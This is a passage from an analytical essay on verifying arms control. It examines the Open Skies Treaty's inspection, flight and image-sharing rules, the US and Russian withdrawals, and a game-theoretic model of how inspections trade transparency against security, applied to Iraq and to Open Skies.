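Up to ten Russian inspectors then search the aircraft. The annexes to the *Treaty on Open Skies* allow them to use X-ray and ultrasonic equipment and a video probe for inspecting narrow spaces. They compare the sensors with the certified ones and look for anything the treaty forbids, such as a receiver for intercepting radio signals. Russia can also ask for a test flight of up to two hours over a calibration target. If the Germans cannot show that their equipment complies, Russia may prohibit the flight. The search guards against the kind of hidden collection that American technicians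 reportedly carried out through UNSCOM's camera relays. Afterwards, the Germans may check that the inspectors have removed all their equipment, which makes it harder for Russia to leave a device behind.

Russia can also require the Germans to use a Russian aircraft, which negotiators called the taxi option. This prevents the Germans from hiding equipment in their own aircraft, but Russia might be tempted to supply poor cameras. The treaty therefore requires the host's aircraft to carry sensors of the maximum permitted capability, and the Germans may inspect and test them.

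The German route may cover any point in Russia, including military bases. Russia can propose changes because of weather, problems at an airfield or a breach of the treaty's planning rules. If the route crosses a firing range, Russia may suggest another height, route or time, but it must still let the Germans observe the range. Russia cannot close airspace on national security grounds. A flight starting from Kubinka may cover up to 5,000 kilometres, but the aircraft may not circle a single point or keep crossing its own path at the same place. This rule seems intended to stop a crew from watching one site for hours. The Senate committee noticed that a country could try to get round it by arguing that an almost circular ellipse was not a circle.

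During the flight, Russia may have two monitors and an interpreter on board, plus another monitor at each sensor control station. They can enter the cockpit, listen to the radio and watch the sensors operate. Russia may forbid the crew to use a camera if the aircraft goes below that camera's minimum height, or to use any sensor if the aircraft strays more than 50 kilometres from its route. The crew may not transmit images from the air, so the Germans cannot send pictures home before the Russians can secure their own copy. In Iraq, by contrast, the US National Security Agency's receivers sent their recordings abroad by satellite relay, and UNSCOM saw only what the agency returned.

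### Developing the film and sharing the copies

The original rules were written for black-and-white film and let each side watch the other closely. The two teams seal the exposed film together. If Germany develops the film at home, it must do so within ten days of leaving Russia, and two Russian officials may watch. They can bring thermometers and chemical tests, and both sides process a test strip first to confirm that the equipment works. Germany therefore has little opportunity to damage the film or withhold part of it.

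Germany keeps the original negative, and Russia can take a complete copy made directly from it. If paired cameras produce two originals, Russia chooses one and Germany keeps the other, so Germany would gain nothing by making one set worse. Parties later began switching to digital cameras. The treaty lets the Consultative Commission approve new sensors and recording formats without a formal amendment, but a single objection can block the change.

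Every other party can also order copies. The flight report lists the route and when each sensor was operating, so a government can request the pictures it wants. Kertysova notes that the government pays only the cost of supplying them. American officials expected this to multiply the treaty's value, because a country could get far more pictures than its own flights would provide.

Every treaty member could get copies of the images, so the observing country could not keep them to itself. The observed country could also see what the visitors had photographed and judge how well its forces had been hidden. But some governments could learn more from the same pictures than others. The United States could compare an Open Skies photograph with satellite images and intercepted communications that a small country did not have. Russia also complained that, because NATO members did not fly over one another,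 it could order too few pictures of NATO countries.

### What happens to the images afterwards

The detailed checks end once each government has its copies. Russia cannot find out whether German analysts follow Article IX, which allows the images to be used only for the treaty's purposes. The Senate committee reported that the negotiators included this restriction partly to stop governments from passing images to terrorist organisations. Russia could complain about misuse to the Consultative Commission, but the Commission decides by consensus, so Germany could block a finding against itself.

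If Russian monitors thought the Germans had misused a sensor during the flight, Russia could use force to keep the aircraft on the ground. The Senate committee found no agreed way short of force to stop the Germans from leaving with the images, and expected that such a dispute could become a diplomatic incident.

The treaty also did not bar intelligence agencies from using the pictures, and the Senate committee expected the US intelligence community to analyse them. A photograph that reassures a neighbour that no army is massing can also help a military planner locate fuel tanks and runways. The negotiators dealt with this mainly by limiting what the sensors could record and giving all member states access to the results. They relied on a promise to govern how the images were used, and American officials later accused Russia of breaking it.

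### What the flights achieved

The parties made roughly 1,500 flights between January 2002 and October 2019, or about 84 a year, although Kertysova gives an average of 100. Although the two countries had equal rights, the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States, according to State Department figures that the Congressional Research Service cites. Only 14 per cent of Russia's flights were over American territory, and the rest were over Canada and other European countries.

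The treaty also allows extra flights outside the quotas if the observed country agrees. Ukraine invited such flights in 2014, and they helped other governments monitor activity along its border with Russia. Kertysova reports that the flights were important for following the fighting in eastern Ukraine and countering false claims about it. They served a similar purpose in 2018, when Russia seized Ukrainian ships and sailors near the Kerch Strait. The option was valuable that year because a quota dispute prevented all regular flights.

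These flights gave other governments evidence they could use without trusting either Ukraine or Russia, but they did not end the fighting. They also depended on Ukraine inviting observers. A government preparing an attack could refuse any flights beyond its quota, and would get three days' notice of the ones it had to accept.

Some of the images had civilian uses. They helped relief work after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the Haiti earthquake in 2010, and showed the spread of an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. The treaty's purpose was military, but its preamble also mentioned possible environmental uses.

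Kertysova suggests that the greatest benefit may have been personal contact, because the flights regularly brought Russian and NATO officers together in the same aircraft. That benefit is hard to measure, and relations between their governments still got worse. The practical benefit to countries without satellites is clearer, because they could choose a place in Russia, send their own observers over it and bring back pictures without asking a larger ally for help.

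## The disputes over Open Skies flights and the two withdrawals

American officials complained that Russia kept foreign Open Skies flights away from parts of its territory and that it learned too much from its own flights over the United States. Russia did restrict access, and America's allies objected to this too. But the United States never published evidence for its most serious charge about the images Russia collected, that Russia was using them to choose targets.

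### The distance limit over Kaliningrad

Kaliningrad is a small, heavily armed region between Poland and Lithuania, cut off from the rest of Russia. In 2014 a Polish observation aircraft flew over it for several hours, and the local airspace had to close to other traffic. Russia then announced a limit of 500 kilometres for each observation flight over the region.

The Russian Foreign Ministry defended this limit in a question-and-answer paper of 26 May 2020, also titled *Treaty on Open Skies*. By then a flight from Kubinka could cover 5,500 kilometres, up from 5,000 in the original treaty. The ministry said that between 2012 and 2014 some countries had used about 1,600 kilometres of this allowance to fly back and forth over Kaliningrad, disrupting its only international airport. Russia had asked them to show restraint, without success. The ministry also argued that the treaty let Russia designate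 an extra airfield in Kaliningrad and set a maximum distance for flights from there, as the United States had done in Alaska.

The U.S. State Department (2019) rejected this argument in its annual compliance report because Russia also applied the limit to flights from Kubinka. A decision of the Open Skies Consultative Commission barred countries from shortening the maximum distance agreed for an airfield. In 2017 Russia rejected three American plans for longer flights over Kaliningrad, and the United States shortened the flights under protest.

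The United States had the better legal case. The German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP) noted that the treaty adjusts maximum flight distances to the size of a territory, allowing 600 kilometres over the Czech Republic and 250 over the Faroe Islands. A lower limit for Kaliningrad would therefore have been reasonable, but the parties had to agree on it.

The limit had little practical effect. According to an article in Riddle, it was only just too short for observers to see all of Kaliningrad. The region covers about 15,000 square kilometres, and a camera that photographs 50 kilometres on either side of the aircraft could cover 50,000 square kilometres on a 500-kilometre flight. Real flights cover less, because they turn, overlap and often photograph a narrower strip. The Russian ministry calculated that one flight could still photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of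 the region, compared with 2.7 per cent for a flight over Alaska, but most of that difference comes from Alaska's size.

In February 2020 Russia let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. James Gilmore, an American ambassador, called the flight "very cooperative" (Reif and Bugos, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*, 2020). Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, replied in May that Russia still treated its obligations as "guidelines or options". Davis thought Russia might have timed the gesture to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

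### The Georgian border

The treaty forbids flights within 10 kilometres of a border with a country that is not a party. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. From May 2010 it cited the 10-kilometre rule to bar flights over a strip of Russian territory beside them. The United States replied that both regions belonged to Georgia, which was a party, so the rule did not apply.

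The Russian ministry calculated that the strip was 0.02 per cent of Russia, and cameras could photograph it from outside. The dispute was really about Georgia's borders, because a government that accepted the exclusion would have gone some way towards accepting that the regions were independent. Russia caused a similar problem when it designated a refuelling airfield in Crimea, which it had annexed from Ukraine in 2014. Lavikainen (2020) pointed out in *Turbulence in arms control* that Western observers who joined a flight there might appear to recognise the annexation.

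Georgia retaliated in 2012 by closing its airspace to Russian observation flights. The Russian ministry complained that Western governments ignored this "blatant violation". Georgia had indeed promised to open all its territory. In autumn 2017 Russia stopped tolerating the ban. The parties could not agree how to divide the 2018 flights, so no regular flights took place that year.

In April 2018 Russia offered to open the strip permanently if Georgia admitted Russian aircraft. Georgia did not, and a year later Russia refused to let a joint Swedish, German and American mission into the strip. Regular flights had resumed in 2019 only because Russia did not ask for any over Georgia.

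SWP suggested a compromise in which Russian guests would join a German flight over Georgia and both sides would state that this did not change the regions' status. The proposal shows that the problem of the flights themselves was fairly easy to solve, but neither Moscow nor Washington showed much interest in solving it.

### The flight refused in September 2019

On 20 September 2019 Russia stopped the second part of an American and Canadian flight, which would have crossed a large military exercise called Tsentr in central Siberia. The Russian ministry said that Russia had approved the whole route, but that air traffic controllers then decided they could not keep the observers safe among so many aircraft and air-defence units. It also said that Russia offered other dates, which the observers declined. The European Leadership Network (2020) reproduced the American finding that Russia had improperly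 denied the flight.

Safety is a legitimate reason to change a route, and the danger may have been real. But one of the treaty's main purposes was to let governments watch large concentrations of troops, and a later flight might have arrived after the troops had gone home. In March 2020 Gilmore said Russia had indicated that it would be less reluctant to allow flights over a major exercise, so perhaps this dispute, too, could be settled.

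### American restrictions in reply

The United States announced its own restrictions in September 2017. It limited flights over part of the Hawaiian Islands to 900 kilometres, stopped waiving certain aviation rules for Open Skies aircraft and ended overnight stays for crews at some refuelling airfields. The State Department described these measures as reversible and consistent with the treaty.

Russia disagreed, and its Foreign Ministry calculated that the Hawaiian limit should have been at least 1,160 kilometres. It also objected that aircraft observing the Aleutian Islands had to stay within 24 nautical miles of the coast, and that crews there worked shifts as long as 14 to 16 hours because they had nowhere to rest overnight. In October 2017 Russia ended overnight stays at three of its airfields for flights involving the United States. It also stopped applying several bilateral arrangements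 that had made the flights easier to run.

The retaliation left both countries with less access than before and did not end the limit over Kaliningrad. Patient diplomacy had worked better elsewhere. In 2016, for example, Russia lifted a minimum flight height over Chechnya that had hindered observers.

### The fight over digital cameras

While American diplomats pressed Russia to allow more observation, some American officers worried about how much Russian aircraft could photograph. Manufacturers were making less aerial film, so the parties agreed they would have to switch to digital cameras. Russia switched first. Its new cameras had to respect the same 30-centimetre resolution limit as the old ones, so the officers worried mainly about how many pictures the cameras could take and what computers could do with them.

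In a written answer to Congress in 2016, General Robin Rand, head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said Russia could keep the raw data from a flight and later sharpen it beyond the treaty limit. The Federation of American Scientists published his answer beside one from Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who ran the navy's strategic missile programme. Benedict did not consider the cameras a significant concern for American nuclear forces, because commercial satellites offered similar pictures and the flights added only a little to Russia's other sources.

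Rand's worry was technically reasonable, because software can recover some detail from a digital photograph, for example by combining overlapping frames. But he said only that Russia might do this, not that it had. The Russian ministry replied that inspectors checked both the cameras and the software that converted the data. That check would catch a program on the aircraft that broke the rules, but not one that analysts ran later in Moscow.

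Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, was the treaty's most prominent critic. In 2015 he told Congress that it "was designed for a different era" and offered to say more in a closed hearing. In March 2016, according to Defense News' *Pentagon Official Decries Russian Flights Over US* (2016), he said that digital processing would give Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on infrastructure, bases and ports. Foundational intelligence is basic reference material, such as the location and layout of facilities. When asked about the flights, Stewart said he would "love to deny" them. The State Department defended the treaty the same day.

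Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded US nuclear forces, made statements that both sides of the dispute could cite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia's Open Skies Flights Prompt DIA "Concern"* (2015) quoted him as saying that the flights had no more effect on his command's capabilities than they had since 2002. Talking Points Memo's *Russia Wants To Start Flying Surveillance Planes Over U.S* (2016), an Associated Press report, quoted a letter he wrote to a congressman a few months after that statement, which said the treaty had become "a critical component" of Russian intelligence collection against the United States. Inside Defense described him as "unflappable" when members of Congress asked about the new cameras that February. Haney may have thought that Russia gained from the flights but that his forces could cope.

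Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued in December 2015 that sharing protected the United States, because Russia had to hand over its pictures and so Washington knew exactly what Russia had photographed. But the State Department itself had complained that Russia was not supplying first-generation copies of the film from its flights over the United States, so the American copies may have been less sharp than the Russian originals.

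Because certification needed every party's agreement, American opponents had several chances to block Russia's equipment.

| Russian aircraft | American resistance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An-30B | US experts refused to approve it in September 2013; a House committee voted in April 2014 to block money for certifying the new sensors | The United States approved it by June 2014 |
| Tu-154 | Stewart and others warned against it in early 2016; three House committee chairmen urged President Obama to refuse that June | The parties approved the camera in 2016 |
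| Tu-214 | The United States alone among 23 countries refused to sign on 11 September 2018 | The United States approved it on 24 September |

The Pentagon had opposed the 2014 approval, according to TASS's *US certifies Russia's new surveillance equipment for Open Skies flights*. Two years later, the House chairmen accused Russia of using the flights "to expand its espionage capabilities", according to Nextgov's *Hill leaders look to block upgrade in Russian surveillance gear* (2016). The U.S. reversal in 2018 took less than two weeks. *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty* (Reif, 2018) quoted an official who said inspectors had confirmed that the aircraft and its sensor met every treaty requirement.

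The United States therefore approved Russian digital cameras three times, under two presidents, after hearing the objections. This suggests that the officials who made the final decisions thought the risk was tolerable, or at least preferable to the damage a refusal would do to the treaty. Brookings' *The case for Open Skies* added that the parties had been discussing the change for a decade and that American officials played a large part in certifying new equipment.

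### The charge that Russia was choosing targets

*Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that American officials told NATO allies in November 2019 that the treaty was "a danger to our national security". On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave. He cited the restrictions on flights and also said that Moscow "appears to use Open Skies imagery" to support a new doctrine of using precise conventional weapons against critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe. The Washington Times (2020) quoted him as saying that Russia had "weaponized the treaty".

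Other officials described the threat differently. The Pentagon said only that Russia "may use" the treaty for military targeting, in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Trump's decision to withdraw from Open Skies Treaty*. William Evanina, the government's counterintelligence chief, made a narrower but more definite claim. In a statement reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *ODNI leaders comment on Open Skies treaty*, he said that Russia had used the flights for years to collect intelligence on civilian infrastructure and other sensitive sites. The treaty allowed Russia to collect such pictures. Officials hedged when they made the new and more serious charge that Russia used them to plan attacks.

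When reporters asked for evidence, Ford said he was "not at liberty to go into some of the details". He added that using the images for targeting was "not a violation per se", though it damaged trust (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *U.S. to Withdraw From Open Skies Treaty*). His concession is surprising because Article IX allows parties to use the images only for the treaty's purposes. *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020), a note in the American Journal of International Law, cited a commentator who also thought the treaty did not prohibit such use, and who found few detailed public allegations. If Washington itself did not call targeting a violation, it had little basis for asking the Consultative Commission to stop it.

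The Washington Times reported that Russia was putting Kalibr cruise missiles, with a range of up to 1,550 miles, on ships and submarines in the Atlantic, and that in 2014 Russian bombers had practised cruise missile strikes on the United States from positions off Canada. This is evidence that Russia had the weapons for such attacks and was preparing to use them, but not that its planners relied on Open Skies pictures, since power stations and ports do not move and their locations are easy to find.

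SWP dismissed the espionage charge by pointing to the escorts, the camera inspections and the sharing of pictures. Those safeguards are a good answer to the fear of hidden equipment, but they do not address Pompeo's complaint about what Russia did with lawful photographs after the flights.

Russian planners may well have used the pictures, since almost any military would use good photographs of a rival's bases. Nobody has shown publicly that they did, or that the flights revealed a target Russia could not have found another way.

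### Satellites and what the Americans photographed

The usual reply to the targeting charge was that Russia could buy equally good pictures. In 2016 the Stimson Center noted that anyone could buy satellite images with a resolution of 25 centimetres, slightly sharper than the treaty's limit of 30. The administration itself cited commercial images to argue that the treaty was obsolete. Marshall Billingslea, the president's arms control envoy, said that commercial images available in seconds now met the treaty's original aim. Critics asked how an obsolete treaty could be giving Russia intelligence it could not get elsewhere.

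The administration's two claims were not strictly contradictory. Russia's satellites were weaker than the excellent American ones, and the Congressional Research Service reported that some American officials worried better cameras would help Russia make up for this. A commercial supplier can also refuse to sell to a hostile military. The flights could therefore have been more useful to Russia than to the United States, though they would still have given Russia only modest help, as Benedict and Gottemoeller had said.

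The United States also used the flights to gather military information. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that American and allied crews had photographed Russian railway lines, which helped analysts understand how Russia might move troops and nuclear warheads. The crews had also photographed the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya and places that American inspectors were due to visit under nuclear treaties. Preparing for those inspections fits the treaty's stated aim of helping to monitor other agreements, but studying how an adversary moves its warheads looks more like ordinary military intelligence.

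Russia's Foreign Ministry made a similar point, observing that American aircraft photographed "not only parks and beaches" in Russia but also civilian infrastructure, and that Washington itself had insisted on opening all territory to the flights. The United States had expected to benefit from this access. According to Masters's *Open Skies*, President George H. W. Bush later wrote that the Soviets would learn little from flying over a country as open as the United States, while Americans "had much to learn about the Soviet Union".

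The United States also kept flying more often than Russia. In 2019 it made 18 flights over Russia, and Russia made seven in return. SWP reported that the United States had planned to use its full allowance of 21 flights over Russia in 2020 but cancelled them on the day it gave notice of withdrawal. That plan is hard to reconcile with officials' claim to NATO the previous November that the United States got nothing out of the treaty.

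### Why the United States left

The United States gave formal notice on 22 May 2020 that it was withdrawing from the treaty, and it left six months later, on 22 November. A 2019 law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days before giving notice, but the administration had not done so. It argued that the Constitution let the president decide. Waiting the 120 days would have delayed the withdrawal until after the presidential inauguration in January 2021.

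Russia's restrictions were the official reason, and the strongest one the administration could document, but they cannot fully explain the decision. The State Department had been reporting its concerns since 2004 and first formally found Russia in violation in 2018. Washington did not claim a material breach, which is one serious enough to justify suspending the treaty at once. Germany said that it, France, Poland and Britain had repeatedly told Pompeo that the violations did not justify leaving. When a reporter asked Ford what Russia would have to do to return to compliance, he said the administration would deal with that when it happened. The lack of a more precise answer makes it less likely that the administration mainly wanted access to Kaliningrad.

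The dispute over images probably did more to help the treaty's opponents than to change its supporters' minds. Critics could tell Congress that the flights endangered Americans at home, which was more alarming than a quarrel about a Georgian border. Donald Trump may also have taken one flight personally. The Moscow Times (2020) cited a New York Times report that he was unhappy about a Russian aircraft that had flown over his golf resort in Bedminster, New Jersey, three years earlier. But the Obama administration had heard the same intelligence warnings and stayed in the treaty.

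The United States also had to decide whether to replace the two old OC-135B jets it used for its missions. The Pentagon had asked for $222 million for new aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association, the House voted in 2018 to remove that money. Congress later provided $41.5 million to continue the work, but Defense Secretary Mark Esper stopped spending it in early 2020 until the administration decided whether to stay in the treaty. Senator Tom Cotton, a longtime opponent of the treaty, was "particularly heartened" that withdrawal would save the money. The sums were too small to decide American policy on their own, but because of them Congress had to vote on the treaty's value year after year.

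The administration's general attitude to arms control was probably the deciding factor. Open Skies was the third such agreement Trump left, after the Iran nuclear deal and a treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles. Lavikainen noted that some influential Republicans believed many treaties that constrained the United States were against its interests. An administration that valued these agreements could have treated Kaliningrad as a dispute to settle, as the Obama administration had.

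Joe Biden had criticised the withdrawal as a candidate, but on 27 May 2021 his administration told Russia that the United States would not return. It cited Russia's failure to comply and had warned allies that rejoining might "send the wrong message". Neither the Congressional Research Service nor Kertysova lists targeting among the administration's stated reasons. The practical obstacles were also growing, as the Air Force had begun retiring its two Open Skies aircraft and rejoining would have needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

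### Russia's demand and departure

The American withdrawal meant that Russia could no longer fly over the United States, but America's allies could still fly over Russia and pass the pictures to Washington. Russia could still observe American bases in Europe, though. In October 2020 the remaining parties agreed how to divide the next year's flights, and Russia moved the flights it would have made over the United States to European countries.

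In November Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov asked the other parties to guarantee in writing that they would let Russia fly over all their territory, including American bases, and would share treaty images only with other parties. Russia submitted a proposal on data security on 11 December. On 22 December it demanded legally binding acceptance by 1 January 2021 and threatened to begin leaving the treaty otherwise. Sixteen European countries rejected the ultimatum on 30 December but offered to keep talking.

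Russia's concern was reasonable, because NATO allies routinely share intelligence and the treaty's bargain had been that a country receiving pictures of Russia would open its own skies in return. According to Kertysova, the Europeans were already committed not to give the images to outsiders and refused to repeat that commitment in a separate statement or agreement. If so, a second promise would have added little, because Russia could not have checked either one, the same difficulty that Washington had complained of.

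On 15 January 2021, five days before Biden took office, Russia announced that it would begin withdrawing. Russian diplomats said they might reverse the decision if the United States signalled that it would return. After Biden refused, President Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June. Russia gave notice on 18 June and left on 18 December.

The data dispute gave Russia a concrete reason to leave, but the loss of access to the United States probably mattered more. Russia had said it might stay if the United States returned, and Kertysova thought American participation was central to Russia's interest in the treaty. The Russian armed forces may also have welcomed the exit. Stephen Sestanovich, a former American diplomat, told Masters that they had wanted for more than a decade to escape restrictions on their weapons and forces.

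### What the allies lost

European countries lost their right to choose a place in Russia and photograph it themselves. Their earlier flights had been useful even when governments disagreed about what the photographs showed, and both sides could still accept that the photographs were genuine. SWP counted 22 Western flights over western Russia and Ukraine between March and July 2014, in the first months of the conflict in eastern Ukraine. The Russian Foreign Ministry claimed that 19 flights that summer had proved there was no Russian build-up on the border, while Western governments insisted there was.

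The Pentagon said it would explore giving allies more of its own images to fill the gap. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, doubted that this would work as well. American officials would need time to remove secret details from satellite pictures, and other governments could dismiss the results as biased or doctored. Open Skies photographs were harder to dismiss because Russian officers had been on the aircraft when the crew took them.

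Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, about ten weeks after it left the treaty. Commercial satellite images had already shown Russian troops massing near the border, so the preparations were visible without observation flights. But members could no longer send a crew to check a particular Russian base, as they had done in 2014.

The treaty is still in force in 2026. OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 parties, whose representatives meet in Vienna. Kertysova argued in 2021 that the treaty would remain useful without Russia, because Ukraine, Georgia and Bosnia and Herzegovina had received more than 40 per cent of the regular flights made by European members and Canada. The war has since made ordinary observation flights over Ukraine impractical. Now that Finland and Sweden have joined NATO, 28 of the 32 parties are NATO members, which do not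 use the treaty to inspect one another.

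## When monitoring can be both informative and safe

Inspections that prove a state is keeping an agreement can also expose it to attack. Coe and Vaynman built a mathematical model of when a deal is still possible and tested it on Iraq and several other cases, though not on Open Skies.

### The choices each state faces

The model has two states, a host that could build new weapons and a monitor that wants to prevent this. The monitor might respond with an invasion, air strikes, support for a coup, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. The model treats all of these as one costly outcome, conflict.

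In each of a series of short periods, the monitor either starts a conflict or offers the host a share of what they are disputing. The host decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can still try to arm in secret.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| τ (tau) | Probability that the monitor detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded |
| λ (lambda) | Probability that one period's attempt to arm succeeds |
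| k | Cost of that attempt to the host |
| δ (delta) | Value of a benefit next period compared with the same benefit now |
| M | Value of conflict to the monitor when the host is open to inspection |
| H | Value of conflict to the host when it is open to inspection |
| C | What the host can expect without a deal |
| N | What the host can expect once it has the new weapons |

The disputed benefits are worth 1 in each period, so permanent peace is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Conflict destroys part of this value, so both states could gain from a deal in which the monitor rewards the host for not arming.

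If the monitor can already learn enough from satellites or spies, the deal needs no inspectors. Otherwise the host has to open up, which raises τ. The transparency-security trade-off is that opening up may also show the monitor where to strike, which raises M and lowers H.

### A floor and a ceiling for detection

A deal with inspections has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that the host must not gain by cheating in secret:

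δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(N − H)

Here S is the surplus from peace, 1/(1 − δ) − M − H, which is what peace is worth beyond what the two states would get from conflict. The left side is the host's expected loss from cheating, which equals the reward it stands to lose times the chance that its cheating comes to light. Cheating comes to light if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons then become known, or if the monitor detects it first. The right side is the host's expected gain from cheating, which equals the chance of success times the advantage of being armed rather than punished, minus the cost of trying. The host complies when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain, and this sets a floor for τ.

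The security requirement is that neither state must gain by abandoning the deal openly:

1 + δM − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The monitor could wait one period and then attack, using what its inspectors had learned, which is worth δM. The host could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth −k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C]. The current period, in which the host has already accepted the monitor's offer, is worth 1. If these three amounts add up to more than permanent peace is worth, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the deal. Since M rises with τ, this sets a ceiling on τ.

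Inspections must be thorough enough to catch enough cheating, but limited enough not to make an attack too tempting. No agreement can work when no level of inspection meets both conditions.

The transparency requirement uses M and H when openness makes conflict more attractive to the monitor than having no deal. Otherwise, it uses the two states' no-deal values.

### A worked example

Suppose δ = 0.9, so permanent peace is worth 10. An attempt to arm succeeds 30 per cent of the time (λ = 0.3) and reduces the host's payoff by 0.1. Once armed, the host can expect a payoff of 7.5. Conflict without inspections is worth 5 to the monitor and 3 to the host, and the monitor cannot detect anything from outside.

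Let s be the military advantage that comes with each unit of detection. Openness then moves sτ from the host to the monitor, so M = 5 + sτ and H = 3 − sτ. These changes cancel, so the surplus S = 10 − M − H stays at 2.

Without a deal, the monitor would fight at once, so the host's no-deal value C is 3. Fighting at once is worth 5 to the monitor, while waiting one period would be worth 1 + 0.9(0.3 × 2.5 + 0.7 × 5) = 4.825. The 2.5 is what the monitor has left after an armed host takes its 7.5.

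The transparency requirement becomes:

0.9(0.3 + 0.7τ) × 2 ≥ −0.1 + 0.27(4.5 + sτ)

0.54 + 1.26τ ≥ 1.115 + 0.27sτ

τ ≥ 0.575 / (1.26 − 0.27s)

The security requirement becomes:

1 + 0.9(5 + sτ) − 0.1 + 0.9(0.3 × 7.5 + 0.7 × 3) ≤ 10

9.315 + 0.9sτ ≤ 10

τ ≤ 0.685 / (0.9s)

| Advantage per unit of detection (s) | Floor for τ | Ceiling for τ | Can a deal work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | None | Yes |
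| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | Yes, between these values |
| About 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.62 | Only just |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.38 | No |

Greater exposure reduces how much monitoring is safe, because it makes attacking more attractive to the monitor. It also increases how much monitoring is needed to deter cheating, because the monitor needs a larger share to stay peaceful, which leaves less to reward the host for complying.

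When s is zero, there is no ceiling on monitoring, and Coe and Vaynman prove that some deal always exists, however quickly the host could arm. Perfect monitoring would leave both states in the same military position as having no deal, while saving them the cost of arming and conflict. Negotiators can therefore make agreement easier by limiting what inspectors learn about other matters, even if detection does not improve.

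The numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure s for a real inspection. In the model, both states also know all the values, and monitoring never produces a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that occasional false alarms would not change the results much, but frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because the monitor might punish an innocent host.

### Why some technologies are easier to inspect

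In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that whether monitoring can be both informative and safe depends on features of the technology. One feature is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it to military use. When distinguishability is low, the monitor needs closer access to detect cheating.

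Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are likely to learn about other weapons or trade secrets. A niche technology has fewer other secrets around it. High integration therefore tends to lower the ceiling, while low distinguishability tends to raise the floor.

Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies, counting some more than once because they changed over time, which gave 29 cases.

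| | Niche | Highly integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | 2 cases, including long-range missiles from 1970. Few obstacles to agreement | 16 cases, including warships and armoured vehicles. States rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections |
| Hard to distinguish | 6 cases, including nuclear technology. Intrusive inspections are necessary but often tolerable | 5 cases, including drones and cyber weapons. Agreements almost always fail |

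They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone". The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

Space technology moved into the dead zone during the 1970s. Early satellites had a few specialised uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair or sabotage it, and armies and businesses came to depend on satellites. The superpowers tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that the inspections it would need might reveal too much.

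Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall into the dead zone too. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make an exception for a state project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every mental task. They argue that it would look different from civilian AI and stay separate from the economy. But Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one large computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. The exception would hold only if a government kept its project on separate machines.

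### UNSCOM in the model

Coe and Vaynman treat Iraq as a case where the least inspection the United States needed was more than Iraq could safely allow. Washington needed thorough inspections because it could see too little from outside, but the organisation that hid the weapons material also guarded Saddam, so inspecting it could expose his security. This explanation fits the confrontations of 1996 to 1998 much better than it fits Iraq's earlier concealment.

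Vaynman and Volpe's categories fit Iraq less well. Nuclear technology is niche, so inspecting it should have been fairly safe for the government. It was dangerous mainly because Saddam had his own bodyguards hide the evidence. A government can make even a niche technology dangerous to inspect by hiding it alongside other secrets.

The American eavesdropping shows another limit of the model, which assumes that exposure rises only when detection improves. UNSCOM's radio scanners fit this assumption, but the antennas reportedly hidden in its camera relays increased Iraq's exposure without helping anyone find weapons. Keeping such devices out would have made inspections safer without weakening detection. Equipment rules like those UNMOVIC later adopted can therefore do more for an agreement than restricting where inspectors go.

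The model assumes that both states know how much inspections reveal, but Iraq may not have known about the antennas. A secret device makes a host more reluctant to accept inspections only after someone discovers it. Other governments may then suspect similar devices in honest inspections.

The model may help explain why Iraq opened its sites in late 2002, when it had most reason to fear an attack, because a host with more to lose from conflict will accept more exposure. Suppose the host's value from conflict in the worked example falls from 3 to 2 because of the threat of invasion. Even with s at 2, the floor falls to 0.43 and the ceiling rises to 0.73, so a deal becomes possible. In the model, however, the monitor should also prefer to keep the deal within that range, and the United States invaded anyway.

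### Open Skies in the model

The Open Skies Treaty does not limit any weapon, so there is no secret arming for τ to measure. The nearest equivalent is preparation for a surprise attack. Tanks and combat aircraft are easy to recognise but highly integrated into ordinary military forces, so Vaynman and Volpe would expect states to accept only restricted inspections of them. The treaty's limits on cameras, routes and timing fit that expectation.

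The model also helps explain why the United States and its allies valued the flights differently. For the same exposure to Russian cameras, a state without satellites gained much more detection than the United States did.

The American withdrawal in 2020 is harder to explain this way because the model treats each state as a single decision-maker. The Obama administration had heard much the same warnings as the Trump administration but stayed in the treaty.

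### The INF Treaty, where better procedures helped

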